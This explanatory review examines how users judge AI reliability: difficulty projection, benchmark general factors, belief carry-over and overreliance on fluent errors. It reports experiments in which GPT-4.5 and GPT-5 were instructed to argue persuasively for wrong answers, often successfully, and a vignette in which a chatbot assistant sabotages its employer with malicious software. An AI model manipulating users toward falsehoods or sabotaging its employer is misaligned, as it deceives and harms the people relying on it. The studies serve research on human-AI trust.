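*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (2026) compares how hard thousands of exam questions were for students and for AI models. The rank correlation was 0.32 for one exam (3,227 questions) and 0.33 for the other (3,244 questions), where 1 would mean that students and models found the questions hard in the same order. A student who found a question hard could therefore expect the models to have somewhat more trouble with it, but would often be wrong.

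Correlations like these can make the link look weaker than it is. Suppose a model fails exactly the 5% of questions that are hardest for people and gets everything else right. Its errors fit human difficulty as well as they could, yet the rank correlation between its results and human difficulty would be only 0.38, because 95% of the questions are tied at "correct". As models approach perfect scores, a low correlation becomes weaker evidence that their remaining errors are on questions people find easy. It is more informative to count how many of the errors are on questions that nearly everyone gets right. Ties of this kind don't explain ChatGPT's flat record on TIMSS, since it failed almost a fifth of the problems and could have shown a much stronger link.

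The best-known evidence for projection measures how hard a task is for people by how long it takes them, rather than how often they fail. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found that these systems succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. The student's three-week tour takes her friend far longer than checking opening hours, so on this evidence the assistant should fail at it more often. But a trend across many tasks can have many exceptions, and a user can't tell from the trend whether a particular task is one of them.

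### More than one kind of difficulty

Such exceptions can follow a pattern. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replace the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover features that make a question harder without demanding more ability. A language model rates how much each question demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. An AI system's answers to a large set of rated questions show what level it can handle on each scale.

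To predict whether a system will solve a new question, the researchers compare its abilities with the question's demands. In their simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4. Exceeding the demands on the other three scales does not make up for this shortfall.

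In this scheme, an AI that can handle one level of a scale can still usually handle the levels below it, but this holds only within each scale. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved behind her back might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in arithmetic. Solving it gives no evidence about an AI's arithmetic, however hard people find the puzzle.

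In tests with 15 language models and 63 tasks, a statistical model used the scheme's ratings and a measure of how easily one could guess the answer to predict success on individual questions. Its predictions were better than those of models that worked from the text of the question. Its advantage was largest on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on. So AI success does follow difficulty when difficulty is measured on several dimensions.

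The two scales that don't measure ability help explain why human difficulty can be a poor guide. One is *atypicality*, or how unusual a question is. A famous maths problem is hard for most people, but an AI may have seen the solution many times during training. The other is *volume*. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although none needs more skill. An AI that gets each sum right 98% of the time will get all ten right only 82% of the time. Human failure rates combine all of these influences into one number, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions for AI.

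A user can ask whether two tasks are hard for the same reason, even though she can't rate every request on 18 scales in her head. Asking this gives her most of what the ratings add to a ranking from easy to hard.

### When projection is a good guide

If the link between the earlier two questions, with success rates of 80% and 40%, is half as strong as nesting implies, then 36% of answerers solve both, 44% solve only the easy one, 4% solve only the hard one and 16% solve neither. An answerer who solves the hard question has a 90% chance of solving the easy one, and an answerer who fails the easy question has a 20% chance of solving the hard one. Under nesting, these chances would be 100% and zero.

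A user who assumes full nesting would change her beliefs in the right direction here, but by twice as much as she should. After the AI solved a hard question, she would stop checking its easy answers, although one in ten is wrong. After it failed an easy question, she would stop asking it hard ones, and miss the one in five it would have solved. If the two skills were unrelated, the AI's performance on one kind of question would give her no reason to change her beliefs about the other.

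The advantage of projection is speed, which is why Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. Someone who ignores human difficulty and learns about each task separately will make fewer systematic mistakes, but she needs many more results and may reject a useful system before she has them. When she has seen only three answers, human difficulty may well be the best information available. After she has seen 60 answers to similar questions, those answers are better information, and she should mostly rely on them.

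The assumption that AI will find hard what people find hard is safest when the harder task includes the easier one. If an AI assistant can't fit three sights and a lunch into one day in Vienna, it is unlikely to manage a three-week itinerary across Europe. People can also trust the assumption when two tasks differ mainly in how much of one skill they need, such as planning two routes with different numbers of connections.

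Success on a hard task is a much less reliable sign of success on an easier one when the two only look like versions of the same job. Planning a rail tour takes reasoning about connections and costs, while giving a museum's correct opening hours depends on having current information. A person who can plan the tour can also check the museum's website, so people rarely have reason to separate the two skills. An AI assistant might plan a flawless route and send the traveler to a museum that changed its hours last month.

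## How far a result on one task changes expectations on another

A student who sees how well her assistant corrects essays but doesn't change what she expects of its itineraries is making a mistake only if its work on essays predicts its work on itineraries. "Predicts" could mean that models that correct essays well also tend to plan trips well, or that a particular model is more likely to get one question right if it got another right, and the first can be true when the second isn't.

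### Why the model's name matters

Suppose there are only three models on the market, and the student's assistant runs on Model C:

| Model | Essays corrected properly | Trips planned well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 22% |
| B | 68% | 42% |
| C | 98% | 62% |

Performance on the two tasks is perfectly correlated across the three models. But if the student knows these rates and knows she is using Model C, she can't learn anything about her trip from an essay, because the chance of a good itinerary is 62% whether the last essay was good or bad.

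Now suppose she doesn't know which model she has, and thinks each is equally likely:

| What she knows | Belief about trips at first | After a clean essay | After a botched essay | After ten clean essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is using Model C | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| It could be any of the three | 42% | 48% | 30% | 61% |

The essay bears on the trip only because it is evidence about which model she has. The less she knows about the model, the more she can learn from one result. Ten clean essays make it almost certain that she has Model C, and more essays after that add almost nothing. Her confidence about trips should never go above 62%, however many clean essays she sees. If she applied the essay record directly to trips, she would end up close to 98%.

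The table also gives the right amount of *carry-over*, the effect of experience on one task on the belief about the next. The models are 30 points apart on essays and 20 points apart on trips. So for every 10 points that her belief about essays rises, her belief about trips should rise by 6.7 points if she doesn't know which model she is using, and should not change if she does.

Most chatbot users know the name of the product, but they may not know which version they are using or how good it is at their task.

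### One score for 41 tests

Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers usually compute the single score per person that accounts for the most variation across all the tests. That score would account for about a tenth of the variation in ten unrelated tests, and all of it if every test put people in the same order with the same spacing.

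Scores on different tests are more strongly correlated among language models than among people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation among models, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

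Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses 41 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In its basic form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is:

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

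Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The index estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, so it doesn't assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. The formula has no term for a model's unusual strength in maths or coding. If the formula were exactly right, a model's results on a few benchmarks would be enough to work out its results on all the others.

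Some of this regularity comes from mixing old models with new ones. Krakauer warns that this inflates the correlations, because early models are bad at nearly everything and late ones are good at nearly everything. He therefore also looked at models from shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The average correlation between two benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

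Four models are far too few to establish a decline. Their scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. But a user choosing among current chatbots is comparing models much more like the last four than like the whole history, so the general factor is probably weaker for her than in the headline figures. Some skills may also be nearly unrelated. In Krakauer's data, scores on a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04.

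In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation across a broader set of newer benchmarks. A second, much smaller component separates models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at vision and advanced maths. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. This component was only borderline significant, but if it is real, knowing who made a model helps predict its strengths beyond its general level.

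Other researchers have found either one factor or three. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to the changing set of models and to benchmark collections that are too narrow.

A general factor in benchmark scores can arise without a general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so developers who raise it improve everything at once. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each separately because customers want all of them.

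The difference matters to a user with an unusual request, such as planning a trip by mountain bus in Georgia. In the deep world, a clean essay is evidence about the assistant's skill at planning that trip. In the contingent world, it is evidence about the assistant's skill at whatever else the developer chose to work on, which may not include this kind of planning. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

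### What a total score hides

A benchmark score is a total, so it doesn't show which tasks a model tends to get right together. Model C's 62% on trips could mean that it plans every European trip well and no others. In that case, a failed plan for Peru is strong evidence about the next plan for Peru and no evidence about Vienna. Or its failures could be scattered at random, so that one result doesn't help her predict the next once she knows the overall rate. Both patterns give the same score, but a single error should change her expectations about similar trips only in the first.

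To tell the patterns apart, researchers need results for individual questions. The best recent evidence comes from the 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which rates questions on 18 scales of demand. It suggests that a model's success on some questions helps predict its success on others that make similar demands. Its success on a question that makes different demands is much weaker evidence, even if people find that question harder. Llama-2 70B, for example, solved an economics problem but got a single-digit sum wrong.

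Respondents in the 2024 survey by Vafa and colleagues left most of their estimates unchanged, but it is hard to tell whether they underrated transfer. The survey didn't name a model, so their responses should be compared with the correlation between performance on different tasks across all the models they might have had in mind. A respondent who imagined anything from a toy to a state-of-the-art system should have learned a little from almost any answer, while one who thought the available models were all about equally good should have learned almost nothing from an answer on an unrelated subject. The survey didn't record how wide a range of models respondents were considering.

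### Starting beliefs on a second task

Biswas and colleagues measured carry-over between tasks directly. Participants did the grammar, travel and picture tasks in one of six orders, assigned at random, which gave 480 starting beliefs recorded after at least one earlier task.

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher than others began the next task about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 in a simpler regression. The researchers count this as irrational because, in their benchmark, a rational user's beliefs reset completely when the task changes. The belief at the end of the grammar task should therefore be unrelated to the belief at the start of the travel task.

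Complete resetting is too strict a benchmark. It suits someone who already knows how good the assistant is at the new task, or who thinks skill at one task is unrelated to skill at the other. The participants had to learn about an unfamiliar assistant from its results. Their situation matches the second row of the student's table, where the correct carry-over was 6.7 points for every 10. Krakauer's correlations give a rough estimate for real models. If models vary equally on both tasks, the right carry-over per 10 points is ten times the correlation, or about 8 points across all his models and about 4 among the newest. By that standard, 3 or 4 points is reasonable and possibly a little low.

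Carry-over misled participants in this experiment because the assistant was scripted to do worst on grammar and best on pictures, which they had no way to foresee. With the previous belief held constant, starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, so participants seem to have had no separate expectation for each task to use instead.

A more serious problem with the figure of 3 to 4 points is that both beliefs come from the same person. Someone who trusts machines in general, or who tends to pick the upper end of a slider, will give high numbers before and after every task even if nothing she learns from one task changes what she expects on the next. Biswas and colleagues found that the result held after adjusting for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking, but in that check they didn't adjust for general trust in automation, the trait that most strongly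 predicted starting beliefs. Their main model gives each participant a personal baseline, but this removes only part of the problem.

The appendix contains two estimates that deal with it better:

| What differs by 10 points | Difference in the next starting belief |
|---|---|
| Belief at the end of the previous task, main analysis | 3.0 points |
| The same, simpler regression | 4.3 points |
| The same, comparing each participant only with herself | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
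| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 points |

The third row shows almost no carry-over once lasting differences between people are removed, but this comparison has its own bias, which pushes the estimate down. A participant who happens to start her second task with an unusually high number will tend to end it high too. She then starts her third task at a more normal level, so a high ending comes just before an apparent drop. With only two starting beliefs per person, the bias can be large.

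The last row is the most convincing evidence of carry-over. The first task was assigned at random, so personality can't explain why people who had just seen a more accurate AI started the next task with higher expectations. The estimate implies that having just done the picture task, where the AI was 90% accurate, rather than the grammar task, where it was 30% accurate, raised people's starting belief on the next task by 5.3 points.

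This is also more consistent with the main result than it looks. By the end of a task, participants who changed their reports had closed only about 30% of the gap between their belief and the AI's accuracy, so a 60-point difference in accuracy would produce a difference of about 18 points in final beliefs. If 5.3 of those 18 points reached the next task, about 3 points in 10 carried over. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the main estimate isn't just due to some people giving high numbers.

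Two features of the design make the last row hard to interpret precisely. Each task always had the same accuracy, so the effect of seeing a 30% success rate can't be separated from the effect of having just done grammar. And people who did travel third had all seen the same two records, 30% on grammar and 90% on pictures, so any difference between their starting beliefs has to come from giving more weight to the latest task. The average of 0.9 therefore probably understates how much a first task affects a second. It may also include some carry-over that isn't justified even if the same system did every task, because the order of the two records was no evidence of how well the AI would plan trips.

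### When a different system failed

People often hear in the news about the failure of an AI system they have never used. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) used 13 experiments with 3,724 people to study how much such a failure counts against other AI systems.

In one of them, participants read about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky would also get such calculations wrong. Two similar experiments used articles about social security payments and unemployment fraud, and a fourth used a short account of wrongly calculated unemployment benefits:

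| Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 202 people with a technology background | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 502 online workers, told the usual error rate | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans. In the fourth experiment, participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more similar to one another than people doing it (5.6 compared with 4.5 out of 7), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for most of the effect. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question quiz, made no difference.

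Everyone in these four experiments had read about a failure, so part of the difference could come from people already expecting more errors from algorithms. Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out in the fourth experiment by telling participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, but they didn't say whether that applied equally to algorithms and people. A further experiment provides stronger evidence against this explanation. When they told participants that the failing algorithm or person belonged to a group whose members had little in common, the difference disappeared. If it had come simply from a low opinion of algorithms, it should have remained.

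Whether it is a mistake to generalize this way depends on how alike the systems are. Longoni and colleagues think that government algorithms are unlikely to be similar, since agencies hire different contractors or build their own. Two chatbots, however, may run on the same model under different names, in which case an error by one is direct evidence about the other. Even chatbots from different companies learn from overlapping text and may share some weaknesses.

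In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment to test whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off other, unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, it does. The abstract of *One Bad Apple* gives the aims and design but no results, so it adds little to the evidence from Longoni and colleagues.

Moral judgments of one assistant also extend to its group, though perhaps no more for machines than for people. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had about 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an assistant who downloaded ordinary software. On a 7-point scale of how likely the whole group was to act immorally, the malicious download raised ratings from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbot assistants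 and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. This time the misdeed counted against all AIs but not against all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But a Bayesian might do the same, because new evidence should change a belief more when it is based on less experience, and most people have dealt with only a few AI systems but have met thousands of humans.

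Biswas and colleagues cite this work as a sign that people fail to judge different systems separately. The work doesn't bear much on accuracy, though. A chatbot that sabotages its employer has shown what look like bad intentions, and a person could be very alarmed by this and still trust a different chatbot's arithmetic.

### One answer and ten answers

Most pairs of questions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues changed nobody's estimate, yet participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues took their impressions of the assistant from one task to the next. The studies differ in several ways that could produce this contrast:

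| | Vafa and colleagues | Biswas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | One answer | Ten answers, each with feedback |
| What people predicted | One specific question | The first question of a new kind of task |
| The system | An unnamed language model | The same assistant throughout |
| Sign of an effect | A person changes her own estimate | People with different experiences or beliefs start at different levels |

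The amount of evidence may explain most of the difference between the survey and the experiment. If a participant's belief about the grammar task should end up 10 points higher after a success than after a failure, and she updates half as much as she should, as is usual, the difference is 5 points. If three-tenths of this carries over, her belief about travel differs by 1.5 points, and few people would move a slider by so little. After ten answers, the difference is large enough to show up in an average over hundreds of starting beliefs. The experiment could therefore clearly show a carry-over that the survey missed, even if its rate was the same in both.

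The predictions also differ in how much they can depend on a general impression of the AI system. A respondent who reads a question about adaptive immunity can judge how obscure it is and whether a language model is likely to have been trained on a textbook that covers it. Someone about to start a travel task has much less information and may rely on how well the assistant has done so far. This would fit the nearly equal starting beliefs for the three tasks, but neither study tested it.

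The two studies also don't settle whether errors carry over further than successes. The survey found only weak evidence that they do. The analysis by Biswas and colleagues fits a single straight line through high and low beliefs, so it would miss such a difference, and Longoni and colleagues examined only failures.

It is also unclear how much of the carry-over comes from beliefs about the specific assistant. A participant may start the travel task with low expectations because the assistant was bad at grammar, because she now thinks less of AI in general, or because she has just spent ten questions reporting low numbers. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying accuracy independently of the task and telling half the participants, before the second task, that a different model was taking over. If those participants' starting beliefs depended on accuracy in the first task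 as much as everyone else's did, it would be hard to attribute the carry-over to beliefs about one assistant.

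## How distorted beliefs lead to overreliance

If the student believes that 80% of her assistant's itineraries are good, one bad itinerary should lower that belief four times as much as a good one raises it. Experiments with language models keep finding people who accept wrong answers, sometimes in place of their own right ones, even though someone who weighs errors this heavily might be expected to use the assistant too little.

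Both things can be true if few of the assistant's errors ever reach her belief. That explanation rests on four premises:

- An error lowers her belief only if she notices it.
- A wrong answer in fluent prose looks like a right one, so she counts it as a success.
- She expects a lot from the assistant before she has seen any results.
- An error in one area leaves her beliefs about other areas unchanged.

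If all four hold, she keeps overestimating the assistant and using it where it fails. The evidence is stronger for some of the four than for others.

### Errors without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* contains the most direct test of whether people have to notice errors. Undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model (GPT-4.5) that the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the groups compared here, the model argued for the right answer in all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

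| Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Adopted the AI's answer after four right ones | After four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to guessing | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Close to guessing | No | 90% | 89% |
| Very sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Very sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not clearly reduce participants' reliance on the model (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). These participants had some awareness of the errors but didn't act on it. They rated the model that had always been wrong as mistaken more often than the one that had always been right, at 4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

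Noticing a model's errors doesn't always stop people from relying on it too much. After feedback showed that the model had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of participants who had little idea themselves still adopted its fifth answer. The researchers estimate that about 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance. Among participants who were very sure of their own answer, only 21% switched, which wasn't clearly more than the roughly 3% expected by chance.

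*Bias in the Loop* (2025) also casts doubt on how much early errors matter. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations of emissions tables. For some, the AI got the first three tables wrong, but this hardly changed how they treated the next seven. They may have missed the errors. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, and according to the abstract, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Perhaps people look less hard for errors when finding one makes more work for them.

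### Fluent answers and what the reader knows

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give some indication of whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the prose. To measure how much of this information gets through, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.50 is guessing:

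| Model | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling the difference. When the researchers had the models include a statement of confidence, readers' confidence closely followed its wording.

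Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions probably explains some of this. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of them right. A reader who expected the models to do as well as they normally do on exams would have guessed too high even with good judgment. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

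People are better at spotting fluent errors on questions they feel sure about. In the first conversation of the two earliest experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed a question they had felt sure about. If the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But on the questions they were least sure about, wrong arguments were as persuasive as right ones. People often ask an AI about things they don't know, so fluent errors are hardest to spot when people most want help.

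In the experiment with feedback, participants' average confidence rose from 21% before the last conversation to 76% afterwards, on a scale where zero meant a pure guess. They got 51% of answers right before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

### High expectations or good arguments

In a later experiment from the same research, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 50%. The researchers hadn't told participants which advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI afterwards.

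People may start with high expectations of AI, or GPT-5 may just have argued better, since its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. Another experiment in the series helps to separate these explanations, because some participants got only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant", with no argument. In the groups with feedback, about 30% adopted the first hint that contradicted them, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation. This gap suggests that high expectations weren't the main reason people were persuaded, because the label alone would then have persuaded nearly as many.

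The researchers conclude that trust in language models tends to start high and fall after errors. A good record can still increase that trust. In a comparison they made after seeing the data, GPT-5's success in persuading people rose from 74% in a first conversation to 90% after four conversations in which it was correct.

Studies don't always find that people start out overestimating an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants, for example, underestimated ChatGPT on problems that people find hard. High starting beliefs lead to overreliance on the tasks where they exceed the system's real success rate, so people's average belief matters less than which tasks they overestimate the system on.

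### Successes that spread too far

The premise that errors stay within their own area has the weakest support, because errors do spread a little. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, nobody changed their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, which fits the premise. But the survey also contained a hint that errors spread further across subjects than successes do. And in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants started a new task about 5 points lower after the grammar task, where the AI was usually wrong, than after the picture task, where it was usually right.

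The explanation can do without this premise, because people also over-rely when they carry a success too far. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do arithmetic and nothing else, and people use it only for arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Anyone who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably assume that it can handle the easier kind, and use it for all three. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

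| | Arithmetic only | Arithmetic and multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can answer | 100 | 200 |
| Questions people give it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Share right | 100% | 67% |

The more capable model solves every question the less capable one solves and 100 more. Yet a third of the answers people get from it are wrong, because they judge how hard a question is for the model by how hard it is for humans.

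The model with the higher share of right answers isn't necessarily more useful. The more capable model gives 100 extra right answers along with its 100 wrong ones, so the two are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The example also assumes that users never notice that the single-variable answers are wrong. If they noticed and stopped asking for those answers, all 200 answers they got would be right.

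Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any two models where the better one correctly answers every question the weaker one does, provided that the better one fails at least one question and the weaker one gets at least one right. In their proof, people give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

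### How sure a user has to be

Suppose a right answer is worth one unit to the user and a wrong one costs her $a$ units. If she believes that the answer is right with probability $b$, she can expect to gain $b$ and lose $a(1-b)$ by using it. She should use it when the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means when

$$b \ge \frac{a}{1+a}$$

A person's *use threshold* is how likely an AI's answer must be to be right before relying on it is worthwhile. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%. A student who would save one evening with a good itinerary and lose the equivalent of nine evenings with a bad one should be at least 90% sure the itinerary is good before she books.

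A belief can fall a long way without crossing the threshold for relying on a system. Say the student's belief of 80% carries the weight of ten observed answers and her threshold is 50%. Even if she notices every error and follows Bayes' rule exactly, she would stop using the assistant only after seven bad itineraries in a row. With a threshold of 90%, she wouldn't have started. So people can weigh errors heavily and still rely on a system as much as before.

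### Scoring eight models

Vafa and colleagues used the same weight $a$ to score how well eight real language models matched people's expectations. For each model they sampled 500 pairs of questions. They simulated what a user would believe about one question after seeing the model's answer to the other, using the BERT model they had trained on their survey. With $y=1$ for a question the model gets right and $y=0$ for one it gets wrong, the score is:

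$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{average of }\;y\,b+a\,(1-y)(1-b)}{\text{average of }\;y+a\,(1-y)}$$

A model scores higher, up to a maximum of 1, when users trust its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. Doubting a wrong answer counts $a$ times as much as trusting a right one.

| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
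| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first at thresholds of 50% and 90% but last at 99%, where the small and much weaker Alpaca 7B ranked first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, so people use them too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

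The score can't really support that conclusion. As $a$ grows, the questions that the model gets right stop mattering, and the score approaches one minus the average belief on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that simulated users gave it roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. A model can score well because users doubt it in general, even if they can't tell which questions it will get wrong.

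Imagine users who end up at 65% after seeing any right answer and at 50% after seeing any wrong one, whatever the next question is. They see one answer from a weak model, which is right 40% of the time, or from a strong one, which is right 80% of the time:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Average belief | 56% | 62% |
| Score at a 50% threshold | 0.49 | 0.57 |
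| Score at a 99% threshold | 0.44 | 0.39 |

These users can't tell where either model fails. They overestimate the weak model by 16 points and underestimate the strong one by 18. Yet the strong model does better than the weak one at 50% and worse at 99%, just as GPT-4 did. It does worse at 99% because users see it fail less often and so doubt it less. Vafa and colleagues simulated similar users, whose beliefs moved toward one average after a right answer and toward another after a wrong one.

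Attributing overuse to GPT-4 at a 99% threshold is also odd, because a user who needs to be 99% sure and is only 62% sure won't use the model. The score still penalizes GPT-4 for the 62% because it is based on users' beliefs, not their decisions.

At the 99% threshold, the first- and last-place models differ by only 0.013, and the paper gives no margin of error. A second measure in the appendix also ranks GPT-4 first at 50% and last at 99%, but at high thresholds it too depends mostly on people's beliefs about questions the model gets wrong. All eight models are now several generations old. The calculus example still shows how a better model could mislead people, but the scores are poor evidence that GPT-4 did.

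### From belief to delegation

Real users move from refusing to accepting gradually rather than at a sharp threshold. Biswas and colleagues found that the odds of delegating rise almost sevenfold for someone who goes from no belief in the AI to complete belief, but a single result moves beliefs by only a few points.

Suppose the student has a 70% chance of letting the AI plan her next trip. A bad itinerary should lower her belief from 80% to 72.7%. By the experiment's estimate, that drop would reduce her chance of using the AI to about 67%. If she updates half as much as she should, as participants typically did, the chance falls only to between 68% and 69%. Even an error she notices therefore changes her behaviour little, which partly explains the puzzle. The estimate is rough because the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random, and because careless reports of beliefs make the link between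 belief and behaviour look weaker than it is.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to delegate based mainly on their beliefs about the AI and less on their confidence in themselves. The difference is small. In log-odds, the effect of belief is 1.92 and the effect of self-confidence is −1.54, each with a standard error of about a third. When the analysis leaves out belief, the estimated effect of self-confidence shrinks to −1.08. This would make sense if people who think well of their own ability also tend to think well of the AI, so the two influences partly cancel out.

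The link between belief and delegation was strongest for grammar, where the AI was right only 30% of the time, and weakest for picture questions, where people delegated often anyway. Inflated beliefs therefore influenced delegation most on the task where delegating did the most harm.

### Overreliance on recent models

The clearest measurement with a fairly recent model comes from the GPT-5 experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In the last conversation, half of the participants had started with the right answer and the advisor argued for the wrong one. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 63% gave up their right answer, compared with 33% of those who talked to a person. Average confidence before these conversations was about 90%. But GPT-5 was following instructions to persuade people of a falsehood. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake may argue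 for it less skilfully, or back down when the user objects.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while working on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers controlled whether the AI's advice was correct. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), correct advice raised people's scores, and wrong advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

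An Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that people accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Some people who accepted a wrong answer might have given the same one without the AI, so the comparison with people who had no AI is better evidence of harm. The 73.2% is also a share of the AI's errors, not of all its answers. If people accepted errors at that rate from an assistant that is wrong once in 20 answers, they would accept a wrong answer about four times in 100.

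Neither time pressure nor financial incentives removed the harm from wrong advice, and Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more surrendered to it more. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that they used GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model. Another experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found the effect in its title even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. A count of switched answers would miss this harm when someone who would have left a question open instead confidently gives the AI's wrong answer.

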